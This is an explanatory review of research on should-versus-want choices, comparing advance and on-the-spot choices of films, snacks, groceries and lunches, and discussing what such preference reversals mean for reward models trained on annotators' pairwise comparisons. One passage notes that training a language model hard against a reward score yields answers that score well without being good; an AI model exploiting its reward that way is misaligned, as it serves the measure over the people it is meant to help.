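# Should-versus-want choices made in advance and in the moment, and what they mean for reward learning

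## Should options, want options and pairwise comparisons

On Wednesday, a subscriber to a film service adds a history documentary to her list, meaning to watch it at the weekend. On Saturday evening, she sees the documentary and an action film on the list, and she watches the action film. The films are the same as they were on Wednesday, but she is now choosing for tonight instead of for later.

Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of switch for decades, mostly in choices about films, food, exercise and money. The switch also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train chatbots and similar systems partly on people's choices between two answers, and those people usually have no use for either answer at the time.

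In the subscriber's case, the documentary is the *should option* and the action film is the *want option*. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) defines the pair by two conditions. The want option brings more utility (benefit or satisfaction) at the moment of consumption, and the should option brings more utility over all later periods combined, with only a slight discount for delay. An action film is more exciting to watch, while a history documentary may give the viewer something to talk about, or even help her make a better decision one day.

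Both conditions compare one option with another, so an option is a should option or a want option only relative to an alternative. *Schindler's List* is the should option when the alternative is *Jurassic Park*, an example from Milkman and colleagues, but it might well be the want option when the alternative is an evening class in accounting. Many pairs involve no conflict. If one film is both more gripping and more instructive than the other, neither label applies.

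A should option is not necessarily the better choice. Suppose the documentary is worth 3 units on the night and 8 afterwards, and the action film is worth 6 on the night and 2 afterwards. The documentary has the higher total, 11 to 8. If its later benefit drops from 8 to 4, it is still the should option, because 4 is more than 2, but the action film now has the higher total, 8 to 7. In a later review, *Want-Should Conflict*, Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues make the same point. They note that some people indulge too little, although they think indulging too much is both more common and more harmful. People disagree about who should decide what counts as a long-term benefit.

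The terms "should" and "want" come from Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni's *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing* (1998). Their field, organisational behaviour, had studied how people manage conflicts with one another, and they argued that conflicts within a person deserved the same attention. They described a person as behaving as if she had a want self and a should self with competing preferences. O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002) found evidence for the distinction in the three studies of *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, and also found that behaviour follows the want self more closely. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, list other terms researchers use for much the same contrast, including "virtue" and "vice", and "utilitarian" and "hedonic".

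### Why a reversal is a puzzle

A person makes an *advance choice* when she chooses something to receive or consume later, and an *immediate choice* when she chooses at the moment of consumption. Here, a *preference reversal* means that she chooses one option in advance and the other in the moment, with the same options available both times. In experiments with films and snacks, people whose choices reverse usually pick the should option in advance and the want option in the moment.

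Such reversals are a problem for the common economic practice of inferring what a person prefers from what she chooses. In the simplest version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option X is at least as good as option Y for her if she picks X from some set that also contains Y. Her choices must be consistent for this to produce a usable ranking. One common requirement, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, is that if she chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y but not X when both are available.

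The subscriber breaks the axiom. Under the simple rule, her Wednesday choice implies that the documentary is at least as good as the action film, and her Saturday choice implies the reverse, so together they count as indifference. But someone who was really indifferent would have no reason to lean towards the documentary on Wednesdays and the action film on Saturdays.

She may have switched because she learned something between the two choices. Perhaps she had a hard week and came home tired. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes of taste are changes in information, prices or income, with the underlying preferences fixed. This can explain a single switch, but it explains a regular pattern less well, because a person who is tired most Saturdays can predict it on Wednesday and could have queued the action film then.

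The pattern can also appear in preferences a person holds at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but prefers two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50. If her way of weighing delays stays the same, she will switch to preferring the one apple on day 50 without having learned anything new. The leading economic explanation is *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now.

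Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) point out in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that economists usually treat the preferences they infer from a person's choices as her true interests. Beshears and colleagues see little harm in this when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But a present-biased person has what they call "two competing sets of revealed preferences", one in her plans and one in her actions. Her choices alone cannot show which set represents her interests, so anyone who wants to serve those interests has to make a further assumption.

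### From comparisons to scores

Developers of AI systems also infer people's preferences from their choices, on a large scale. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

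Most of the judgements in the middle step are *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person reads a prompt and two possible answers and marks which answer is better. People find this easier than giving each answer a consistent mark out of ten, but it produces wins and losses rather than the scores that training needs.

The usual bridge between the two is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical rule from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B, the rule as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state it is:

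P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result. Equal scores give a chance of one half. As the gap widens, the chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring option approaches 1.

Training runs this calculation backwards. Nobody knows the scores at first, so the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B, a gap of about 1 between the scores fits best. The reward model is a neural network that reads the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can also score answers that no person has compared, which is why developers build it. In the early recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the comparisons covered some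 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert, and the final step used another 31,000 prompts.

In that final step, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Enough training to raise the score will produce answers that score well without being good. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train behaviour, and that a small error in prediction can matter a good deal in training.

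RLHF is now only one part of how developers tune a language model. For mathematics and much of programming, they can often check answers automatically and reward the model for being right, so annotators' preferences matter little. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Should and want options are most likely to conflict in this kind of training, where no program can check the answer and someone has to judge which one is better.

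### Comparing answers without using them

Late on Sunday night, a student asks a chatbot for help with a homework problem. The chatbot could give the solution, or it could explain the method and leave the last step to the student. For most students, the explanation is the should option and the solution is the want option. The student may well choose the solution, but a paid annotator comparing the same two answers on a weekday morning, with no homework due, may well mark the explanation as better.

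That possibility raises the question of whether comparisons collected for training are more like advance choices or immediate ones, and which kind a system should learn from. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, report that the major companies employ teams of full-time annotators to label this data, and these annotators mostly judge answers to other people's prompts. However, ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to their own query and asks for a preference, which is much closer to an immediate choice. Cai and Li see users as the best judges of answers to their own questions, but they worry that many click carelessly and propose a statistical filter to find the attentive ones. Such a filter does not solve the student's problem, since a student can choose the bare solution with full attention.

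Seeing two answers side by side is another reason, besides distance from use, to expect annotators to lean towards should options. Milkman and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour and considered two settlements. One paid both parties the same amount, and the other paid the participant more but the neighbour more still. Participants who rated the settlements one at a time rated the equal split higher, but those who saw them together preferred the larger payment. Milkman and colleagues class the larger payment as the should option, and they find the same pattern in studies of job offers and charitable giving. A rival explanation is that some features, such as the number of entries in a dictionary, are hard to judge without a comparison. Under either explanation, annotators may judge an answer differently from a chatbot's user, who normally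 sees only one.

Annotators may also consider how their answers will affect the system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites experiments in which people who believed that their responses would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. An annotator who does this is judging what the machine ought to do rather than what she would enjoy reading.

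But annotators' comparisons may not resemble choices made in advance. Someone who queues a documentary expects to watch it herself, and she knows her own tastes. An annotator has no such stake and may be working quickly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including mistaking length for helpfulness and preferring fluent wrong answers. Both errors favor surface appeal over long-term benefit.

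Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, go further and argue that current training data captures immediate approval but misses what people think once they have acted on an answer. They asked eight people to rate their own conversations with chatbots straight away, and again after a related event such as a booking confirmation. In the 71 conversations with a second rating, the clearest change was in trust, which mostly fell. The sample is tiny, and participants said they changed their ratings after checking the facts or reconsidering their options, so the result shows people learning about an answer's quality more than a conflict between should and want. It does show that people can rate an answer long before they use it and still judge it by first impressions.

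Annotators' inconsistency complicates all of this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and ten of them repeated their judgements three days later. These ten favoured the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model can tolerate a good deal of random inconsistency, which shrinks the gaps between scores but leaves the better answer with the higher score. A bias that most people share, however, can change which answer scores higher. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) finds that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets runs in particular directions, but does not test for the effect of distance from use.

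The standard method doesn't account for people's tendency to choose should options more often in advance than in the moment. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) points out that it implicitly treats judgements from different annotators, framings and contexts as interchangeable. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people queue the documentary for the weekend, but only 40 would pick it on the night. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first set of choices scores the documentary 0.85 above the action film, while one fitted to the second scores it 0.41 below.

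## Film and snack choices made days ahead and on the spot

In a 1999 experiment, 34% of people picked a highbrow film, such as *Schindler's List*, when choosing what to watch that evening, and 63% did when choosing for a week later. In an experiment published in 1998, 99 of 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam asked for a piece of fruit when choosing a snack a week ahead. When the day came, about 70 of those 99 took chocolate, crisps or nuts instead.

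In *Applications of Present Bias*, a set of slides for a university economics course, Bushong (2022) cites these two experiments as evidence of preference reversals. The film experiment compares groups of people who chose in different ways, so it can't show how many individuals would change their minds. The snack experiment does show individuals changing their minds, but everyone chose in the same order, first for later and then for now.

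### Films for tonight and films for later

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) studied people who make a series of choices between should and want options. People can make these choices all at once, such as by queuing a month of films, or one at a time, such as by picking a film each evening. Choosing all at once mostly means choosing for later, so Read and colleagues expected people who do this to pick more should options than people who choose one at a time.

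They defined a vice, their word for a want option, as something with a small immediate reward and a large delayed downside. That fits cigarettes better than romantic comedies, whose delayed downside is at most a wasted evening. But the prediction doesn't depend on a large downside, as long as the highbrow film is the should option.

Participants made real choices from 24 films, including highbrow ones such as *Schindler's List* and *The Piano* and lowbrow ones such as *Mrs. Doubtfire*, *Sleepless in Seattle* and *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. According to Bushong, 66% chose a lowbrow film when picking for that night, 37% when picking for seven days later and 29% when picking for fourteen days later. The lowbrow share fell by 29 points with the first week of delay but only 8 more with the second, so whether the film is for now seems to matter more than how far off it is.

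These shares do not by themselves show a preference reversal. Suppose a viewer wants to see one comedy and two serious dramas over the next two weeks, and puts the comedy first because she is tired tonight. A group of viewers like her would have a high share of lowbrow choices for tonight and a low share for later. But if asked again in a week, each would still choose the drama she had planned, so no one's preference would have reversed.

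People who choose all their films at once choose the later ones in advance, while people who choose one at a time choose every film on the day. Both groups watch the later films at the same time, but they choose them at different times. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman found that people who chose all at once picked more highbrow films. If viewers were only deciding which day to watch each film, both groups would watch about the same number of highbrow films.

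They also found that people who chose all their films at once picked a more varied set. A taste for variety could by itself lead someone who would otherwise pick a comedy every night to include a highbrow film, so the delay may not explain all of the difference between the groups.

A comparison between groups also doesn't show how many people would switch. A fall in the highbrow share from 63% to 34% could mean that 29 people in 100 drop the highbrow film and nobody moves the other way, or that 45 drop it and 16 take it up. In the second case, much of the movement would be ordinary fickleness, which would not show in the average. An advantage of comparing groups is that people who chose day by day had made no earlier choice for that day, so they had no plan to feel bound by or rebel against.

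Accounts of the experiment differ on the timetable. In one printed by The Washington Times (2010), participants watched the first of three films straight away, the second two days later and the third two days after that. Bushong gives gaps of a week and ties each share to a date, so his version is more specific. The length of the gaps matters for judging how quickly the effect sets in. If the shorter gaps are right, a two-day delay is enough to make most people choose the highbrow film.

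The sorting of the films is also debatable. Bushong tells his students that he chose neither the films nor the labels, and *Four Weddings and a Funeral* is an odd example of a vice. "Highbrow" describes a film's reputation rather than its appeal to a particular viewer, and someone who finds *The Piano* enthralling may well pick it both for tonight and for next week. Such viewers make the measured difference smaller than it would be if each person had sorted the films themselves, so imprecise labels are unlikely to have created the effect.

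Reputation is a more serious worry. People choosing for a distant evening may go by what others praise, since they don't yet know what mood they will be in. That would produce the same figures even if nobody thought about long-term benefit. *The Washington Times* reported that most people put *Schindler's List* among their three films because their friends had told them how great it was, and that most of them did not watch it on the first day.

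The experiment with lottery tickets helps a little here, because nobody gains much prestige from a lottery ticket. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman offered a choice between instant-win tickets, whose holders can find out immediately whether they have won, and prize-draw tickets, whose holders have to wait for the draw. As with films, people who chose several tickets at once leaned more towards the prize draw than people who chose them one at a time.

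A prize-draw ticket is an odd should option, though, because it won't improve anyone's health or mind and few people feel they ought to buy one. The result is good evidence that people want rewards sooner when they are choosing for now, but weaker evidence that they follow their principles when they are choosing for later.

### Fruit and chocolate at work

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked the same people to choose a snack twice. They visited banks, insurance companies, a hospital, several shops and the University of Amsterdam, and told employees that they were giving away free snacks. Each person first chose a snack to be delivered a week later, at a stated time of day. The researchers did not say this was an experiment, so participants had little reason to try to please a psychologist.

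A week later the researchers came back at the promised time and asked each person which snack they wanted right then, instead of handing over the one they had ordered. Many people felt they should take what they had ordered, but the researchers told them they could have any snack and that there was plenty of each. When some asked whether the researchers knew what they had chosen the week before, the researchers said no and showed them a list with only names on it. Participants could therefore switch freely, and as far as they knew, nobody would notice.

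The six snacks were apples, bananas, Mars bars, Snickers bars, paprika crisps and *borrelnoten*, which are peanuts in a crunchy coating. Eighteen people had first judged a longer list and rejected oranges as too messy to eat at work. Another 18 then ranked the final six by healthiness, and all of them put the two fruits on top. The healthy label therefore has stronger evidence behind it than the highbrow one. Read and van Leeuwen did not ask anyone to rank the snacks by pleasure. They thought it was clear that sugar, salt and fat would have more immediate appeal for most people.

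They also varied hunger. Participants made each choice either just after lunch, when most would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. This produced four groups of 50. When participants ordered, they knew what time of day the snack would arrive, so they could take their future hunger into account.

The table shows how many people in each group chose an unhealthy snack, and how many switched. Read and van Leeuwen give the switching rates as percentages, so the counts here are rounded to the nearest whole number.

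| When ordering | A week later | Unhealthy, in advance | Unhealthy, on the spot | Switched away from fruit | Switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 of 50 (78%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 9 of 11 | 2 of 39 |
| Full | Hungry | 27 of 50 (54%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 19 of 23 | 2 of 27 |
| Hungry | Full | 22 of 50 (44%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 19 of 28 | 0 of 22 |
| Full | Full | 13 of 50 (26%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 23 of 37 | 1 of 13 |
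| All participants | | 101 of 200 (50.5%) | 166 of 200 (83%) | 70 of 99 | 5 of 101 |

About half of the participants ordered an unhealthy snack, and 83% took one when the time came. The increase was statistically significant in every group.

Random choice can explain why 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, but not why only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Four of the six snacks were unhealthy, so a person picking at random had a two in three chance of getting an unhealthy one. If all 200 people had forgotten their orders and picked again at random, about 66 would have switched away from fruit and about 34 would have switched to it.

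People who had ordered chocolate hardly ever changed their orders, although they were as free to change as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that others switched only because the researchers reminded them that they could have anything.

### Why equal hunger matters

Hunger could explain some of this switching without any conflict between should and want. For example, a woman who has just finished lunch might order an apple for five o'clock on a day the following week, then take a Mars bar instead because she is very hungry by then. She may have misjudged how hungry she would be, and would have ordered the Mars bar if she had known.

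People find it hard to imagine wanting what they will want in a different bodily state, which Read and van Leeuwen call an *intrapersonal empathy gap*. Participants allowed for their future hunger. Of those who would be hungry at delivery, 66% ordered an unhealthy snack, compared with 35% of those who would be full. But their hunger while ordering also affected their choices, though it had no bearing on what they would want a week later. Of those who were hungry when they ordered, 61% ordered an unhealthy snack, compared with 40% of those who were full.

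People are therefore not always detached when they choose a snack in advance. Even though they won't eat it until later, how they feel physically when they choose affects their plans.

Misjudged hunger does not fully explain the shift toward unhealthy snacks, because the shift also appeared in the two groups who were, on average, as hungry when they ordered as they were at delivery. Between ordering and delivery, the unhealthy share rose from 26% to 70% among those who were full both times, and from 78% to 92% among those who were hungry both times. Across both groups, 32 of the 48 people who had ordered fruit switched away from it, and 3 of the other 52 switched to it.

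The rise is smaller in the group that was hungry both times, but that group also had fewer people who could switch away from fruit. Only 11 had ordered it, and 9 of them switched.

The evidence is even clearer for participants who were hungry when they ordered and full a week later. Unhealthy snacks rose from 44% of what they ordered to 82% of what they took. If hunger were all that mattered, that share should have fallen.

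Read and van Leeuwen conclude that participants were willing to ask their future selves for restraint they would not exercise in the present. They compare the participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such a smoker knows how strong the craving is because she feels it as she makes the promise.

One weakness of this interpretation is that the researchers inferred hunger from the time of day instead of asking people how hungry they were. Some people skip lunch, and others snack in the afternoon. These habits matter little for the averages, since they should make people hungrier than expected about as often as less hungry. But they mean that the groups were in the same state only on average. People can also misjudge things other than hunger, such as how tempting a chocolate bar will be when someone offers it to them.

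A difference between women and men fits the idea of a should-want conflict. Earlier research had found that more women than men saw sweet foods as pleasant but unhealthy, so Read and van Leeuwen predicted that women would order no more unhealthy snacks than men in advance but would take more of them on the spot. The results matched the prediction, and the difference on the spot was statistically significant. If the earlier research is right, the reversal was larger among the people for whom fruit was more clearly a should option and chocolate a want option.

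### What a fixed order can hide

Every participant in the Amsterdam study ordered in advance first and chose on the spot second. No group ordered twice, a week apart, for the same later delivery, which would have shown how often people change an order when nothing has become more immediate. The second choice therefore differed from the first both in being for immediate consumption and in being a repeat.

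Choosing twice may make the reversal look too small, because people may stick to an order once they have made it. Read and van Leeuwen noticed that groups who had ordered more fruit also took a little more of it, even when equally hungry at delivery. Among those hungry at delivery, 88% of the people who had ordered while full took an unhealthy snack, against 92% of the people who had ordered while hungry. Among those full at delivery, the figures were 70% and 82%. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that participants anchored on their earlier choice, and that planning to eat well is worth doing even if one will probably give in.

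This hopeful idea rests on differences of two people in one comparison and six in the other, and the researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing the data. If they are right, people who had never placed an order would have taken even more chocolate, and the rise from 50.5% to 83% understates the difference between choosing in advance and choosing on the spot.

Repetition could also have the opposite effect if someone who asked for an apple last week feels that she has already shown good intentions and earned a Snickers. The snack experiment can't rule this out. The film experiment makes it less likely as a general explanation, because participants who chose day by day also picked fewer highbrow films, even though they hadn't promised anyone they would watch one that evening.

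Loss of participants is a smaller problem. The researchers took orders from 60 people in each group and analysed the first 50 they found again at the right time of day. They failed to find only 14 of the 240 people. Even if all 14 had chosen fruit and stuck with it, the overall result would barely change.

### Later studies of the same switch

Other researchers do not seem to have repeated either experiment with the original procedure and options. Milkman and colleagues, who took the hypotheses for their study of online rentals from the 1999 film experiment, cite one other laboratory study of film choices, by Khan in 2007. They list it as evidence of present bias in choices of both films and foods.

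The study closest to a repeat of the snack experiment also comes from the Netherlands. Weijzen, de Graaf and Dijksterhuis (2008), in *Discrepancy between snack choice intentions and behavior*, asked 585 office workers which of four snacks they would choose, and a week later let them choose from the same four. Two of the snacks were healthy and two were not, so picking at random would favour neither kind.

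The unhealthy share rose from 51.3% of intended choices to 60.5% of actual ones, an increase of about 9 points, compared with more than 32 in Amsterdam. Of the 285 people who intended to take a healthy snack, 78 (27%) took an unhealthy one. Of the 300 who intended to take an unhealthy snack, 24 (8%) took a healthy one.

If the people who switched towards fruit did so only because they were fickle, and people who had chosen fruit were fickle at the same rate, then fickleness accounts for 8 of the 27 points among those who intended to eat healthily. This rough calculation leaves 19 points for the appeal of the unhealthy snack. The same calculation for Amsterdam leaves about 66 of the 71 points.

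Several differences between the studies might explain this. Only 35% of the office workers were women, against 58% of the participants in Amsterdam, where women showed the larger reversal. The office workers also rated the fruit as slightly more pleasant than the alternatives, a candy bar and a waffle, at 6.8 against 6.2 on a nine-point scale. For many of them, fruit may have been both the healthier and the tastier option, so they had no conflict to resolve. That would account for a small reversal, and it shows that researchers can be wrong about which option people will find more tempting. These explanations are uncertain because the studies differed in too many ways at once.

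Weijzen and colleagues also tried to predict who would abandon a healthy intention. They measured dietary habits and attitudes, including how much people restrained their eating and how much they ate in response to emotions. None of these measures significantly predicted who would switch.

In a later study, *Predictors of the consistency between healthy snack choice intentions and actual behaviour*, Weijzen, de Graaf and Dijksterhuis (2009) shortened the delay to a day. The 538 participants picked one of eight snacks on paper, and the next day they chose from eight different ones. Because they could not choose the same snack again, they could not feel obliged to repeat their choice or bored at the thought of it. Of those who had intended to choose a healthy snack, 24% did not, close to the 27% who had switched after a week in the earlier study. As with the film shares, most of the change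 seems to come with the first short delay, though the two snack studies used different foods and different people.

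## Film rentals, grocery orders and canteen meals

In the Amsterdam experiment, the share of people choosing an unhealthy snack rose by more than 32 percentage points between ordering and delivery. Studies of customers using their own film subscriptions and grocery accounts found much smaller shifts, usually a few percent or less. One study of canteen lunches found no shift in how healthy the whole meal was.

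### Films by post

Some of the best evidence on films comes from Quickflix, which in 2006 was the second-largest online DVD rental company in Australia. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked. Each customer had a queue, which listed the films she wanted to rent in order. When she returned a disc, Quickflix posted her the film at the top of the list. The exchange typically took two days.

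In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman and colleagues treated queuing a film as an advance choice and picking one of the discs at home to watch as an immediate one. Quickflix recorded when each disc went out and came back, but not what customers watched or when, so Milkman and colleagues assumed that customers returned films in the order they watched them.

If people lean towards want options when choosing for now, they should keep documentaries longer than action films. They should also be more likely to return the second of two rented films before the first when the first is more of a should film. Milkman and colleagues tested both predictions on 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers between March and June 2006. These customers kept a disc for 12 days on average.

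The test required a score for every film, so Milkman and colleagues paid 145 American volunteers to rate films from 1 to 7 on how much each was a want film and, separately, how much it was a should film. Subtracting the want rating from the should rating gave a *should-minus-want score*. Only 500 of the rated films were in the Quickflix catalogue, so the researchers worked out how the score varied with genre, age and other recorded features, and used that formula to score all 17,258 films in the catalogue. Being a documentary raised a film's score by almost two points, while being a comedy lowered it by about 0.8. The highest score went to *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning 1942 documentary about the fighting in Papua New Guinea, and the lowest to *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

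This formula is crude and explains only 44% of the variation in the volunteers' average scores. The volunteers could also earn a bonus for rating films close to the group average, which rewards guessing a film's reputation. But five research assistants who were paid a flat fee gave broadly similar scores, and using their ratings instead made no meaningful difference to the main results.

### A few hours longer on the shelf

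Milkman and colleagues compared each customer's rentals with one another, which matters because people who like documentaries might also be slow to return everything. For the same customer, a film whose score was one standard deviation higher stayed out about 2% longer, or about six hours for a disc kept for 12 days. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average film and one that outscores five in six others. The difference is larger between films near opposite ends of the scale. The researchers estimate that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* a day and a half (17%) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

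To look for reversals, they took pairs of films that a customer had rented consecutively, with the second sent out before the first came back. Customers returned 1,478 of the 11,964 pairs out of order. The rate was 13.3% when the first film had the higher should-minus-want score and 11.3% when it had the lower one. Adjusting for differences between customers reduces the gap to 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The evidence is stronger when the analysis uses the size of the difference between the two scores. Each standard deviation by which the first film's score exceeds the second's adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a reversal.

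Most of these reversals have little to do with should and want. In the 11.3% of cases, customers had ranked the film with more want appeal first but returned the other one before it. If people normally change their plans at that rate, the appeal of want films accounts for only about 120 of the 1,478 reversals, or 8%. In Amsterdam, by contrast, nearly everyone who switched moved towards the unhealthy snacks.

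The true gap is probably wider than 2 points, because some customers may have watched the first disc and posted it back before the second arrived, which left them no chance to reverse the order. Milkman and colleagues didn't know how long discs spent in the post, so they assumed one day, which they think is almost certainly too short. Assuming a longer time makes the effect bigger, but it could bias the sample towards films that people keep longer anyway.

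They also repeated the holding-time analysis for each of the 3,915 customers who had rented enough films. Of these customers, 55% tended to hold higher-scoring films longer, compared with about 50% expected by chance. With only about 26 rentals per customer, the individual estimates are noisy, and a small effect shared by everyone could produce the same split as a large effect in a few people, so the 55% can't be read as the share of people who are present-biased. The average effects from these separate analyses were two and a half to seven times as large as the main estimates, although these customers also rented more films than most.

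The results by genre are less consistent. Foreign films stayed out about 5% longer than otherwise similar films and dramas about 1.6% longer, while comedies and science fiction came back slightly sooner. But documentaries, which had by far the highest should-minus-want scores, stayed out only about 1% longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps subtitles deter people at the end of a long day more than factual content does. That would still fit a should-want conflict if effort makes a film less enjoyable in the moment, but the volunteers' scores would then leave out part of the reason people put off watching a film.

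### Good reasons to keep a disc

Popular films came back sooner than others, which is evidence against the idea that people keep should films longer because they like them more and want to watch them again or lend them to friends. Films with high should-minus-want scores were also slightly less popular than others. When Milkman and colleagues looked only at the 200 most popular titles, the effect of the score on holding time grew by more than 30%.

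People may have been keeping should films for the right mood, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Someone who feels like watching *Schindler's List* only twice a year may sensibly keep it on hand for a long time without having any problem of self-control.

Milkman and colleagues argue that if this were the explanation, customers would have no reason to change their habits with experience. If they were procrastinating, they might learn to do it less. The effect did shrink with experience. For customers with an average number of rentals since the start of the year, a film whose score was one standard deviation higher stayed out 2.1% longer. For customers with one standard deviation more rentals, it stayed out 1.3% longer. Customers also rented slightly more should films over time, though that trend could be chance, so the effect didn't shrink because they gave up on those films.

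This is suggestive, but rather than learning self-control, experienced customers may have learned which serious films they enjoy and queued more of those, which would also shrink the effect. The results for individual customers are also weak. The effect shrank with experience for 51.4% of 1,900 frequent renters. Milkman and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but it is only about 27 people more than an even split, and chance would often produce a gap of that size.

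They also surveyed 121 people who said they had rented a should film first but returned it after a want film. About 65% said the want film was more appealing when the time came to choose. Another 31% said they were saving the should film for when they were in the mood, which sounds sensible, although some of them may have overestimated how often that mood would come. The other 4% said they had liked the should film so much that they kept it longer.

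### Groceries for later in the week

The same researchers looked for a similar pattern in food shopping. In *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010) analysed more than a million orders placed with a North American online grocer in 2005 for delivery one to five days later. A panel of 154 people rated 117 categories of groceries on should and want scales, as the volunteers had done for films. Cookies, wine and ice cream were the strongest want categories. The ten strongest should categories included fruit, vegetables and milk, but also oral hygiene, first aid and laundry products, which few people buy in place of want foods.

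Again, the researchers compared each customer's orders with that customer's other orders. For orders placed two to five days before delivery, each extra day raised the share of spending on fresh food by 0.24 percentage points, or about 37 cents in an average order of $155. The share spent on the ten strongest want categories fell by 0.06 points, or 9 cents. If total spending stayed the same, ordering on Monday instead of Thursday for a Saturday delivery would shift about a dollar to fresh food. Customers also spent about 2% less in total for each extra day, perhaps only because they were less sure what they would need.

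The trend doesn't extend to next-day orders, which made up 74% of the total. These contained about as much fresh food as orders for two days ahead, and if anything slightly more. Milkman and colleagues tried to explain this with a survey of 230 people, who imagined ordering groceries for different days. Those ordering for tomorrow listed more items for particular meals, and respondents said such items were more likely to be should foods than items bought to stock the pantry. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the result.

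Even the fastest delivery came the next day, so none of these customers was choosing food to eat right away. The study therefore compares short delays with longer ones. It doesn't test the change from a short delay to none, where the film and snack experiments suggest that most of the shift in choices happens.

Customers also chose how far ahead to order. A week when someone orders five days ahead may also be a week when she has time to cook. Milkman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of the delay.

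### Lunches ordered before and at lunchtime

To find out whether the delay itself changes what people order, researchers have to control when each person orders. VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein (2016) did this with lunches in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?*, after first looking for a pattern in existing orders. These were 1,389 online lunch orders from 394 employees of Humana, an American health-care company, who had ordered whenever they liked during the morning or early afternoon. The average lunch had 551 calories, and each extra hour between ordering a lunch and collecting it was associated with 31 to 38 fewer calories, depending on the statistical adjustments.

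In the experiment that followed, 296 employees had to order before 10 a.m. for two weeks and between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. for another two. Some had the early weeks first and others had the late weeks first. Lunches averaged 568 calories when ordered early and 598 when ordered late, a 5% reduction that did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086).

Even that may overstate the evidence. The first group of participants showed no significant effect, so the researchers recruited a second group, marked the low-calorie meals on its menu, and combined the results. Adding participants after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely. Employees could also skip ordering on days when the rule didn't suit them. If the effect is real, few of them noticed it. In a survey at the end, 87% of respondents thought they ordered equally healthy lunches at either time.

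The kitchen needed half an hour to prepare each meal, so even late orders were placed at least that long before the food was ready. In a third study, VanEpps and colleagues removed this wait by offering free lunches to students whose classes ended around midday. About half of the 195 students ordered before class, and the rest ordered after class, just before they received their food. The students had agreed to take part before they knew when they would order, so those who ordered early were not simply the more health-conscious ones.

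Students who ordered before class chose lunches with 890 calories on average, 11% fewer than the 999 for those who ordered on the spot. The sandwiches had almost the same number of calories in both groups. Most of the difference came from drinks, side dishes and the choice between a cookie and fruit. Students who ordered early did not seem to plan to make up the calories later, as only 44% intended to have an afternoon snack, compared with 65% of the others.

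VanEpps and colleagues think the effect was larger among students than in the office because the students' food was available immediately. That fits the results, but the two settings differed in other ways. The students' lunches were free and averaged nearly four items, compared with 1.4 in the office, so students had more extras to leave out. Students who ordered after class were also hungrier, though hunger did not explain a statistically significant part of the difference.

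### Main dishes and desserts in a Bavarian canteen

In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) let people put together complete meals, because a heavier main dish may cancel out the benefit of a healthier drink ordered in advance. They invited 73 students to a college canteen in Bavaria once a week for three weeks. The students chose one lunch for that day and another for the same day a week later, from the full menu of about 25 dishes and with a budget of €4 or €5.

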